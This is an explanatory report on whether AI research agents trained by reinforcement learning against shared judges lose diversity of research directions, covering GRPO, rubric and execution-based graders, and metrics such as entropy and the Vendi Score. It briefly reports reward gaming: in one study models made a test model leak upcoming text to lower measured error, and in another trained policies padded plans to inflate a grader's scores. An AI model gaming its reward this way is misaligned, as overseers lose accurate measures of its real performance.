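# Loss of diversity in research directions when AI research agents are trained against shared judges

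## How research agents are trained and graded

A research agent is an AI system that proposes research ideas or plans and may also run the experiments. Most are large language models with access to tools such as a code editor and a cluster of processors. A laboratory can improve such an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent produces a research proposal or result, a judge gives it a score called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The judge may be a language model with a list of criteria, a model that predicts results, or an actual experiment.

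A judge takes work to build but almost none to copy, so one judge could easily end up supplying the reward for a great many agents. Those agents might then pursue a narrower range of research than they otherwise would. This possibility matters most in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because nobody there knows yet which approach will work. Alignment researchers follow several research agendas, which set out the problems they work on and why. Examples include interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. If a shared judge favoured one agenda, the others could lose most of their agents without anyone having decided that they should. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training many agents against one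 judge and counting the alignment agendas they choose. The available experiments test related questions, so an answer has to rest partly on inference from them.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. That count includes a good deal of engineering, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. An agent that repairs a broken data pipeline has no real research direction, so the number of agents on that platform whose directions could narrow is smaller than 30,000, perhaps much smaller.

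### One round of training

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output and answers by sampling from that distribution, which is called its policy. The same prompt can therefore yield different proposals. If someone asks an agent how to make a small model better at mathematics, for example, its policy might put 30% of the probability on proposals to change the training data, 20% on proposals to change the reward, and tiny amounts on thousands of rarer ideas. Training moves probability from some of these proposals to others.

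A common algorithm for doing so is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse for improving reasoning in language models. GRPO takes one prompt, samples a group of outputs from the current policy, obtains a reward for each, and compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the output's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

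Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

A group of eight research plans might receive rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the best plan gets an advantage of about +1.6 and the worst about −1.6. The two plans at 0.6 get zero, but they would get a positive advantage in a group with a lower mean, because each plan is scored only relative to the others in its group. If all eight plans received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the round would provide no training signal, as *RePO* (2025) points out.

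GRPO usually includes two limits on how the policy changes. Clipping limits the incentive to change an output's probability by much in one update. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, typically the model as it was before this training. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) describes the penalty as limiting drift. Many implementations set its weight to zero, which leaves nothing in the objective to pull the policy back towards the spread of proposals it started with.

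### What the judge has to go on

GRPO does the same calculations with rewards wherever they come from. Judges base their rewards on different information, and this affects which proposals can score well.

A language model can grade a research proposal using a rubric, a written list of criteria. It can check whether the plan includes a control group or stays within a budget, but it has only the text of the proposal and the rubric, with no direct evidence on whether the idea works. This method is fast, and it can be used in fields such as medicine, where trying out every plan from a half-trained model would be slow and unethical.

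A trained verifier is a model that developers fit to past proposals and their known outcomes so that it can predict the outcome of a new proposal from its description alone. Its errors are probably largest for proposals unlike any it was trained on, which are also the ones for which a prediction would be most useful.

A judge can grade an idea by running it as an experiment and measuring the result. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a judge in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* for two machine-learning problems: training a small language model from scratch as efficiently as possible, and fine-tuning an existing one to solve mathematics problems. A coding model takes an idea written in plain English and makes ten parallel attempts to implement it as changes to a baseline program, with up to two repairs for an attempt that does not fit the existing code. A scheduler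 then runs the modified program on free processors. For training from scratch, the reward is the reciprocal of the model's prediction error on held-out text after 25 minutes of training. For mathematics, the measure is the best accuracy on held-out problems within a fixed time.

Running the experiment gives the most direct evidence of the three, but the result also depends on which model writes the code. When Claude-4.5-Sonnet wrote the code for its own ideas on the mathematics task, 84% of them ran and gave a valid result. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, the share fell to 42%. A good idea that the coding model cannot implement gets no credit, so executed experiments favour ideas that are easy to code as well as ideas that work. They can also be gamed. Several times during early development, models altered the small language model so that information about upcoming text leaked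 into its predictions, which lowers the measured error without improving the model. Si and colleagues responded by fixing the evaluation settings and having the small model predict one piece of text at a time.

### Rubric training in detail

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to turn a research goal into a research plan. They took both the goals and the rubrics from published papers. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick read each paper and picked out up to three insights. For each insight, it wrote a goal describing the situation the researchers had faced beforehand, drafted fifteen rubric criteria and summarised a reference solution. Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet then cut the criteria to ten and scored the candidates, and the team kept the best one from each paper. The machine-learning collection has 6,872 training goals, each with its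 own rubric and each from a different paper accepted at the NeurIPS or ICLR conference.

One research goal is to find an automated way to rewrite the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. Several of the ten criteria in its rubric repeat conditions from the goal, such as full automation and the capacity to handle many tools, but others are new, including one that requires a trial-and-error procedure imitating how people become proficient with a tool. That criterion reads more like a description of the source paper's solution than a condition any solution must meet, and a sound plan that worked from logs of past tool use might lose the point. To that extent, the rubric rewards resemblance to one published answer. It is hard to say how often this happens. Machine-learning experts judged 84% of the criteria to be at least necessary for a good plan,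 so by their judgment a good plan could do without about one in six.

The grader during training is a frozen copy of Qwen-3-30B, the model that training starts from. It can usefully grade the model being trained because it has the rubric and the reference solution, which that model does not see. For each criterion, the grader examines the relevant part of the plan and lists any violations of seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws, weak justification and needless cost. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the list is empty. The reward is the fraction of criteria satisfied, minus one point if the plan exceeds 750 words or breaks the required format. The team added the word limit after early runs produced longer and longer plans. A long plan is more likely to touch on each criterion, and language-model judges also tend to favour length. Training used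 GRPO with groups of eight plans and no KL penalty.

Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training, on 100 machine-learning goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave it an average of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the original. This is good evidence that training against a rubric judge can improve research plans by human standards. But the experts preferred the trained model's plan only 36% of the time on feasibility and 44% on clarity of execution. Training had made the plans more complicated, which the Qwen grader used for the reward did not detect. Its scores for cost and effort efficiency rose during training, while those from Claude-4-Sonnet, which was not used for the reward, fell. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge at about step 120, and later plans included superfluous detail that may have inflated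 the Qwen grader's scores. The team used the model from step 100.

A policy trained this way therefore comes to fit its particular grader, including the grader's blind spots. The grader and the seven general guidelines are shared across all 6,872 goals, and only the ten specific criteria change from one goal to the next. In ablations with a smaller model, dropping either the criteria or the guidelines made the trained model's plans clearly worse, so both affected what the model learned.

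Another sign that the common part matters is that a model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on goals from recent preprints in the sciences and economics, where it did better than the model trained on preprints. It is unlikely to have learned much about machine learning from medical papers. Goel and colleagues conclude that their models learn what is desirable in research plans generally. But the models may have learned what language-model graders reward, since the 15% and 17.5% come from a panel of three other language models applying the same grading scheme. When such a panel followed the instructions given to the human experts, its majority verdicts agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both explanations are probably partly right, because the experts did prefer the trained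 models' plans in the one field where they were asked to judge them.

Switching off the KL penalty also raised scores. Claude-4-Sonnet judged that the smaller model's plans satisfied 29.7% of criteria after training without the penalty and 23.3% after training with it. A developer who cares about the quality of individual plans therefore has a reason to remove the penalty, which keeps the policy near its original spread of outputs.

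### Choosing a problem and choosing a method

Researchers choose which problem to work on and which method to use on it, and these two choices are easy to confuse. For example, someone who chooses to study whether language models deceive their users could probe a model's internal activations, stage conversations in which the model would benefit from deception, or change the training data and observe the effect.

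Most experiments with research agents leave only the method open. In the rubric study, the agent is given a goal, and Goel and colleagues state that judgments of novelty and value stay with the human researchers who write it. Si and colleagues let their agents choose from a wide range of methods, from adjusting numerical settings to inventing a new architecture, but the agents always work on one of the same two problems and towards the same score. An agent in that set-up cannot conclude that faster training is the wrong thing to work on. If its proposals narrow, they cover fewer method families, which are groups of ideas that share an underlying approach to the given problem.

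Losing alignment agendas would mean a narrower choice of problems. Evidence about methods is relevant because the same training algorithm could affect the choice of problems in the same way if the judge scored that choice, but this is an inference. A judge can compare two ways of lowering the same error rate on a common scale, but it has no ready scale for comparing a project in interpretability with one in scalable oversight. The reward would then depend much more on what the rubric's writers considered important, or on what was treated as important in the papers behind it.

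For now, people still make most of these choices. Anthropic measures automation on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the fourth level, a person supplies a high-level prompt and supervises while the AI does most of the task. Mint reports that Claude had reached this level for 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026. The AI identifies the problem itself only at the fifth level, and Anthropic found none of the measured work there. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the company for eleven weeks and published its findings in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and used the models largely as research assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

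## How the spread of research directions is measured

To find out whether training has narrowed an agent's research, an evaluator samples proposals before and after training, groups those that pursue the same direction, and calculates how widely the proposals are spread across directions. Grading proposals one at a time can miss the narrowing, since a hundred copies of one original idea could each earn a high novelty score. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, raises this problem and calls for a signal computed over the whole set of accepted proposals.

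The hard part is deciding when two proposals pursue the same direction. Evaluators either compare the texts automatically or sort the proposals into families.

### Comparing the texts

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with related content usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

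The simplest measure built on this is the share of non-duplicates. The evaluator picks a threshold τ, goes through N proposals in order, and counts a proposal as new if its similarity to every earlier one is at most τ:

share of non-duplicates = (number of new proposals) / N

The result depends heavily on the threshold τ, and sometimes no value of τ works. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an example from ideas for fitness products. Two people suggested eating more fruit, but they worded it differently and their texts had a similarity of only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions included sensors, tracking and a companion app. Merging the fruit ideas requires τ to be below 0.37, but keeping the kettlebell and jump rope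 separate requires it to be at least 0.71.

Training can change how an agent writes, which is a problem for before-and-after comparisons. If a rubric encourages every plan to use the same sections and stock phrases, the measured similarity between plans will rise even if the agent still chooses from the same range of methods.

The share of non-duplicates also tends to fall as the sample grows, because later proposals have more earlier ones to match. Pools should therefore be compared at equal sizes. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) uses rarefaction, which means repeatedly drawing smaller samples from a pool of 150 outputs and plotting how diversity grows with sample size.

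Mean pairwise distance avoids the threshold by averaging over every pair of proposals:

D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − similarity of i and j), summed over all pairs i < j

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) applies mean pairwise distance, D, to 219,655 ideas from AI research agents. D levels off as the number of directions grows, so a small drop can mean a large loss of diversity. If a large pool divides evenly among m directions with nothing in common, D is about 1 − 1/m, and going from eight directions to four lowers it only from 0.875 to 0.75. The mean can also hide repetition. A pool of fifty unrelated ideas, each proposed twice, has a high D even though the average distance from a proposal to its nearest neighbour is zero. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten also report this nearest-neighbour distance.

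Any of these distances needs a sensible baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, using answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the similarity came from the answers sharing a prompt, although some of it survived a stricter comparison. Research proposals written for the same goal will also share vocabulary, even if human researchers write them independently.

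### Sorting proposals into families

A clustering algorithm can identify research directions automatically. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, study autonomous research loops, in which an agent repeatedly edits a training program and keeps the edits that improve a score. They embed a one-sentence description of each edit's purpose, cluster the descriptions, and count the clusters that have gained a member in the last 20 iterations. This measures directions more closely than comparing lines of code does, because the code can keep varying while the ideas converge. But the minimum cluster size is five, so a direction that the agent has tried only three times isn't counted. The count also gives a cluster of five the same weight as a cluster of two hundred.

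Shannon entropy takes the sizes of the families into account. If a share p_k of the proposals falls in family k, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

and the effective number of directions is 2 to the power of H. This is the number of equally common families that would give the same entropy. An agent that spreads its proposals over four families in shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% has an entropy of 1.75 bits and an effective number of about 3.4. With even shares it would have 2 bits and exactly 4. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, and the effective number is then e to the power of H.

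Entropy estimates tend to be too low in small samples because rare families may not appear. He et al. calculate entropy over windows of 20 accepted edits, so the changes over time are more reliable than the absolute values.

Simply counting the distinct families among the good proposals has a further flaw, which d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out for problems with several correct answers. If P is the chance that an output is correct and q_c is the share of correct outputs that give answer c, the expected number of distinct correct answers in K attempts is

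Σ [1 − (1 − P q_c)ᴷ]

The average number of distinct correct answers found in a fixed number of attempts rises with P, the probability that an output is correct. If a model is right 25% of the time and divides its correct outputs evenly between two answers, eight attempts yield 1.3 distinct correct answers on average. If training then makes the model right every time but splits its outputs 90/10 between those answers, eight attempts yield nearly 1.6, although its correct outputs have become much less varied. The same could happen with research plans if training makes more of them feasible. D'Aliberti and colleagues instead use the probability that two correct outputs give different answers, 1 − Σ q_c², where q_c is the share of correct outputs that give answer c. In this example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

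The share of the largest family is easier to interpret than entropy and often shows concentration early. *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports it for models that propose improvements to software, along with the fraction of prompts for which all eight sampled proposals fall in one family. The largest share doesn't show how the remaining proposals are distributed. If one family has half the proposals, the other half could all be in a second family or could be spread evenly over ten more. The effective number of families is 2 in the first case and 6.3 in the second.

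The Vendi Score gives an effective number without any families. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table K of the similarities between all n items, divide it by n, and compute the eigenvalues λ_i of the result, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score equals n if the n items have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. If items in the same family have similarity 1 and items in different families have similarity 0, the score is the effective number of families. Unlike mean pairwise distance, it doubles when the number of equally common, unrelated directions doubles.

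A Vendi Score is only as good as the similarities it is calculated from. With the cosine similarities from the fitness example, the two fruit ideas count as about 1.9 ideas and the kettlebell and jump rope ideas as about 1.5, though the fruit ideas should have the lower score. Zou and colleagues calculate a Vendi Score from weighted word counts, so it measures surface diversity. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting that controls how much rare items matter. An evaluator worried about losing small research agendas would want a low value, which makes the score more sensitive to rare items.

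### Comparing proposals with a reference

Other measures compare an agent's proposals with a reference, such as the methods that human researchers used. Coverage is the fraction of the reference families that appear at least once among the proposals. An agent that puts 99% of its proposals in a single family can therefore still have full coverage if the sample is large. Coverage also has other meanings. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), "normalized coverage" appears to be the effective number of research paradigms divided by the number available, which is seven.

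Total variation distance takes the shares into account. If r_k is the reference share of family k, it is

TV = ½ Σ |p_k − r_k|

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no family in common. It measures resemblance, which is different from spread. Suppose 70% of human papers use method A, 20% use B and 10% use C. An agent that proposes only A is at a distance of 0.30 from them. An agent that divides its proposals evenly among the methods is at 0.37, so the narrower agent gets the better score.

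Spread can change while resemblance to a reference stays about the same. In Zou and colleagues' data from an industrial recommender system, GRPO training raised the largest family's share of proposals from 42% to 50%, but the distance from the reference barely changed, from 0.238 to 0.232. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares populations of language-model agents with human research communities, found a similar pattern. Across four ways of giving agents context, the diversity of the papers they cited varied about threefold, while how closely they matched human research hardly changed.

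A reference also reflects the habits of whoever produced it. If alignment researchers have neglected a promising agenda, an agent that also neglects it will look well calibrated.

### One agent and many agents

A laboratory that runs many agents needs to know how varied their pooled output is. Suppose there are M agents that write equal numbers of proposals, and agent i chooses direction k with probability p_ik. The pooled share of direction k, written p̄_k, is the average of p_ik over the agents. The entropy of the pool then splits exactly into two parts:

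H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_i H(p_i) + JSD

The left side is the population diversity. The sum on the right is the average within-agent diversity. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each agent's distribution from the pool:

JSD = (1/M) Σ_i Σ_k p_ik log₂(p_ik / p̄_k)

The identity follows from writing the logarithm as log₂ p_ik − log₂ p̄_k. The log₂ p_ik terms sum to minus the average within-agent entropy. In the other terms, averaging over the agents turns p_ik into p̄_k, which leaves the pooled entropy. So JSD is the pooled entropy minus the average within-agent entropy. It is the number of bits someone learns about a proposal's direction from being told which agent wrote it, and it is zero if all the agents have the same distribution over directions.

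Ten agents choosing between directions A and B can illustrate this:

| What the ten agents propose | Pooled entropy (bits) | Average within-agent entropy (bits) | Divergence between agents (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All propose only A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five propose only A and five only B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each splits evenly between A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five propose A 90% of the time and five propose B 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

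Testing one agent cannot distinguish a population that proposes only A from one in which five agents propose only A and five propose only B, because the tested agent proposes a single direction in both cases. Pooled entropy cannot distinguish the second population from ten agents that each split their proposals evenly between A and B, since it is one bit for both. The difference would matter if the developer replaced nine of the agents with copies of the tenth, because pooled entropy would then fall to zero if each agent proposed only one direction but stay at one bit if each split evenly.

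Estimating the two parts requires several proposals from each agent. With only one proposal each, every agent appears to have zero entropy, so ten identical agents that each divide their proposals evenly among research directions look like ten specialists.

Most published figures on training measure diversity within a single agent. Zou and colleagues sample from one policy at a time, and He and colleagues average their measures over separate runs. If those runs had narrowed to different families, their pooled entropy would be higher than the per-run average.

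Some recent work separates the two levels. Tang and Yang calculate mean distances between ideas from different models and from different agent frameworks, and *Artificial Hivemind* treats repetition by one model separately from similarity between models. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) similarly compares ideas that a model generates from the same set of papers with ideas from different sets. The most useful example is probably Deng, Brucks and Toubia's, although it concerns product ideas. They treat each session with a language model as a separate source of ideas. Giving each session the persona of a different ordinary person made the sessions differ more from one another but the ideas within a session more alike. An intervention can therefore raise one part of the total spread and lower the other, and an evaluator who measured only one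 part would misjudge the intervention's effect.

### Who draws the families

Entropy over families depends on how changes are sorted into families. Zou and colleagues sort changes to a language-model training program into five families: system, optimizer, architecture, attention and loss. The scheme used by He and colleagues has a category for architecture but none for attention, so a change to the attention mechanism would presumably count as architecture. An agent that alternated between changing attention and changing other parts of the architecture would score 1 bit under Zou and colleagues' scheme and 0 under He and colleagues' scheme.

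He et al. checked their scheme for classifying edits more thoroughly than most. They took 187 edit descriptions from other groups' research loops, clustered them, and merged overlapping clusters into nine categories, which covered 96.4% of the sample. They fixed the categories before running their own experiments, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. A keyword-based program then labelled the edits. Its labels agreed with a language model's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on 200 edits, and with the majority label from three human annotators at 0.81 on 300 edits.

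Those kappas show that different labellers apply the categories in the same way, but not that the categories are the right ones. To test the choice of categories, He and colleagues recalculated their main result with other sets. With the original categories, on the task of training a model to follow instructions, entropy fell by 0.58 nats between iterations 30 and 300, which is a 44% fall in the effective number of directions. The fall was 34% with four broad categories, 55% with seventeen narrow ones, and about 40% with nine drawn at random from the seventeen. The effective number of directions therefore fell with every set, but the size of the fall depends a good deal on how fine the categories are. All these sets come from the same 187 edits, so they may share the same biases. An entropy estimate computed directly from the embeddings, without categories, also fell.

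Using a language model as the labeller brings further risks. It usually works from the agent's own description of an idea, so an agent that learned to describe one method in several ways could get several labels for it. If the labeller is also a near-copy of the judge, it may miss the same distinctions that the judge misses. Evaluators can guard against these risks by checking what the agent did. He et al. wrote a program to inspect the code and found that 71% of late edits on one task changed the optimizer or learning-rate schedule, close to the 74% they got from the descriptions. D'Aliberti et al. avoid the problem by choosing tasks, such as graph colouring, in which a program can identify each distinct solution.

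No program can identify a research agenda in that way, and alignment has no agreed taxonomy of agendas. The families in these studies are ways of working on a given problem, as are the eleven used in an experiment with parallel agents on an alignment problem. He and colleagues had to derive new categories even to move from machine learning to speeding up ordinary software. For agendas, the choice of categories could easily affect measured diversity more than training does. If 60% of a population's projects are in interpretability and 40% in scalable oversight, the effective number of agendas is just under 2. Dividing interpretability into three equally common subfields raises that number to 3.8 with no change in what the agents do.

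An evaluator can at least fix the categories before training, use the same ones afterwards, and report results at several levels of detail. They would still need a rule for classifying projects that belong to more than one agenda. For example, a method that uses a model's internal activations to help people supervise it belongs to both interpretability and scalable oversight. If agents moved towards such projects, the measured range of agendas could grow or shrink depending on the rule.

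## How varied AI research ideas are before reward training

GRPO can only reinforce proposals that the model samples. If a model almost never proposes some research direction, that direction has little chance of earning a reward, however good it is. The range of ideas a model starts with therefore limits what reward training can preserve. The experiments in this section measure that range without further training on a research reward. They use general-purpose models, which have learned to predict text and to give answers that people like.

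### Four thousand ideas per topic

In an early measurement, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) built an agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had it write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, including safety, factuality and mathematics. All the ideas had to be about prompting, which means improving a model's answers by changing its instructions. Each request included the titles and abstracts of ten related papers, along with the titles of the agent's earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

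The team then removed duplicates, defined as ideas with a cosine similarity above 0.8. About 5% of the ideas remained, roughly 200 per topic. The agent repeated itself more as it went on, so longer runs mostly produced more duplicates.

Yet when 79 researchers in the same study reviewed individual ideas without knowing who had written them, they rated the agent's top ideas as more novel than those of 49 human experts.

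The figure of 200 is limited evidence about how the model compares with people, because each expert wrote only one idea and nobody knows how many duplicates 4,000 human ideas on one narrow topic would contain. The figure also depends on the pool size and the threshold for counting ideas as duplicates, and it comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

### Human and model ideas from the same papers

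Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, add a human comparison and use newer models. They started from 11,683 papers published in *Nature Communications* or at three machine-learning conferences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models then each proposed an idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, giving nine model ideas to compare with each human one.

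GPT-5.4-mini labeled each idea with one of seven motivations, such as a missing explanation, a risk of failure or a disconnect between two literatures, and one of seven kinds of method, such as formal derivation, measurement or synthesis. On 150 papers, its labels agreed with those of two of the researchers at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods.

Chen and colleagues report normalized entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum. With seven categories, 7 to the power of that figure gives the effective number of categories:

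| Source of ideas | Effective number of motivations (of 7) | Effective number of methods (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9 | 4.2 |

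The models' research ideas differ from people's more in motivation than in method. Most of the difference comes from ideas that aim to connect separate literatures, methods or kinds of evidence. These made up 47.1% to 64.2% of ideas, depending on the model, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Between 22.5% and 38.7% of each model's ideas also proposed combining or unifying existing approaches, compared with 5.1% of human ideas. In a closer analysis of two of the models, 34.2% of ideas mainly integrated one thing with another and under 1% mainly replaced a component, while 9.1% of human ideas proposed a replacement.

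Part of this gap may come from the task. The prompt gave a model a handful of papers and instructed it to find research gaps across them, which encourages proposals that connect them. The human authors had no such instruction. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other wordings, and replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers moved the two models they tested slightly further from the human pattern. But every version still started with a small set of papers, so the size of the gap could depend on this way of asking.

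The human ideas also come from thousands of research teams and had all passed peer review, whereas each model's row covers ideas from that model alone. The table therefore compares a research community with one model, which is the right comparison for a laboratory that gives its research to many copies of one model. It can't show that any single researcher has broader interests than Claude.

Better models don't seem to produce more varied ideas. In each of the three families that supplied two models, the larger or stronger one had the narrower range of motivations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human ones for being specific and avoiding boilerplate, but their motivations were much less varied. Letting a model reason at length before answering narrowed the range further in both cases tested. For Qwen3-8B, the effective number of motivations fell from 3.6 to 2.5,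 and the share of ideas about connecting things rose from 49.7% to 71.1%.

### Newer models and separate sessions

Evidence from outside science is more favourable to newer models. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked models to propose products that would appeal to college students and cost at most $50. MBA students had done the same exercise in 2021, before chatbots could have helped them. Diversity was measured as the mean pairwise distance between 100 ideas. The students' ideas scored 0.773, compared with 0.585 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024.

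The improvement was uneven. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored only 0.495, partly because it kept proposing desk organizers. The newest model in the comparison dates from February 2025, so these results can't show whether the improvement continued. Because mean distance levels off, the small remaining gap to the students could understate the difference in the number of directions.

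GPT-4o's ideas were more varied when it wrote them in batches of a hundred (a diversity score of 0.679) than when it wrote each one in a fresh session (0.452). Within a batch, the model can see its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them, but in a fresh session it can't, so it tends to return to the same ideas. Research agents that run in parallel without sharing notes are in much the same position as the fresh sessions. A developer who measured variety from one agent's list of ideas would therefore probably overestimate the variety of a hundred agents working alone.

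### Whether different models repeat each other

A laboratory could try to avoid this repetition by using models from several companies. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by pooling 25 product ideas from each of four vendors' models. The pool scored 0.763, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. It is possible to work out how far apart the models were. Their own scores average 0.736, and for any idea in the pool, 24 of the other 99 come from the same model and 75 from a different one. If x is the mean distance between ideas from different models, then

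0.763 ≈ (24/99) × 0.736 + (75/99) × x

which gives x ≈ 0.77. Two ideas from different vendors were thus about as far apart as two ideas from the student pool. The practical gain was small, though, because GPT-4 Turbo alone scored only 0.007 less than the pool.

Results are less encouraging for general open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* compared 25 models on 100 such questions and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models. Some answers shared whole phrases. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

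For their stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the low end of the similarity range between models is roughly what different ideas would produce anyway. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, but how that compares with human repetition is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

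Their own test also shows that models from different companies can tend towards the same answer. They asked fifteen models from three companies for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may simply have learned a human habit.

The direct evidence on how similar models' research ideas are comes from one pair of models. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had read the same papers, their ideas had an average similarity of 0.83. The human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's. The data on how often models gave each motivation cover more models and are more informative. All nine models in that study, from five families, gave connecting separate work as the motivation at least 47.1% of the time. Any mixture of their ideas would therefore also give it at least that often, about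 four times as often as the human papers. Two models could still connect different things, so using several vendors probably makes the details of proposals more varied but does little to vary the reasons behind them.

### What preference training contributes

Developers usually train a chat model on people's preferences before releasing it. Annotators compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. A general-purpose model has therefore often been through one round of reward training before anyone trains it to do research.

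Training an agent against a reward model could narrow its ideas even if the annotators have broad tastes. *Artificial Hivemind* collected ratings from 25 people for each answer and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less closely where people rated answers about equally. If a reward model scores one of several equally popular answers higher, training will favour that answer even though people don't prefer it.

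That result shows how preference training might reduce variety, but not how much it does. Ibrahim and colleagues list preference training and the original training on text among the likely causes of repetitive output, but they rely on earlier work and did not test this. *Artificial Hivemind* leaves the cause open and suggests that models may also have learned from text written by other models. A proper test would give the same research prompts to a model before and after preference training. Chen and colleagues tested only finished models, as did Terwiesch and colleagues, so their results can't separate the effects of the two training stages.

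Models that have had more training do not always produce less varied ideas. DeepSeek R1, a version of DeepSeek V3 that reasons before it answers, produced more varied product ideas than V3, scoring 0.752 against 0.700. Preference training probably accounts for some of the narrowness in research ideas, but there is no good basis for estimating how much.

### Whether better prompts remove the problem

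Bland prompts may explain much of the lack of variety in these experiments. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) compared 35 ways of asking GPT-4 for product ideas. The best approach had it draft a list, revise the entries to make them bolder and more different, and then write them up. This raised the estimated number of distinct ideas it could produce from about 3,700 to 4,700. In the later study by Terwiesch and colleagues, giving GPT-4o a series of random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised its diversity score from 0.679 to 0.757. Some plausible instructions backfired. For example, repeatedly asking for bolder versions of existing ideas lowered the score to 0.575, as many of the products were given a scent.

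Ibrahim and colleagues obtained larger gains with more recent models on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. Telling a model to make its answer stand out from other likely answers raised the mean pairwise distance by 0.04 to 0.06. The gain was 0.13 to 0.25 when the model also first named five broad directions and then wrote the same number of answers in each. On average, seven or eight of these answers had as much entropy across clusters of similar answers as all 150 from the plain prompt. The models could evidently name directions they rarely took by default.

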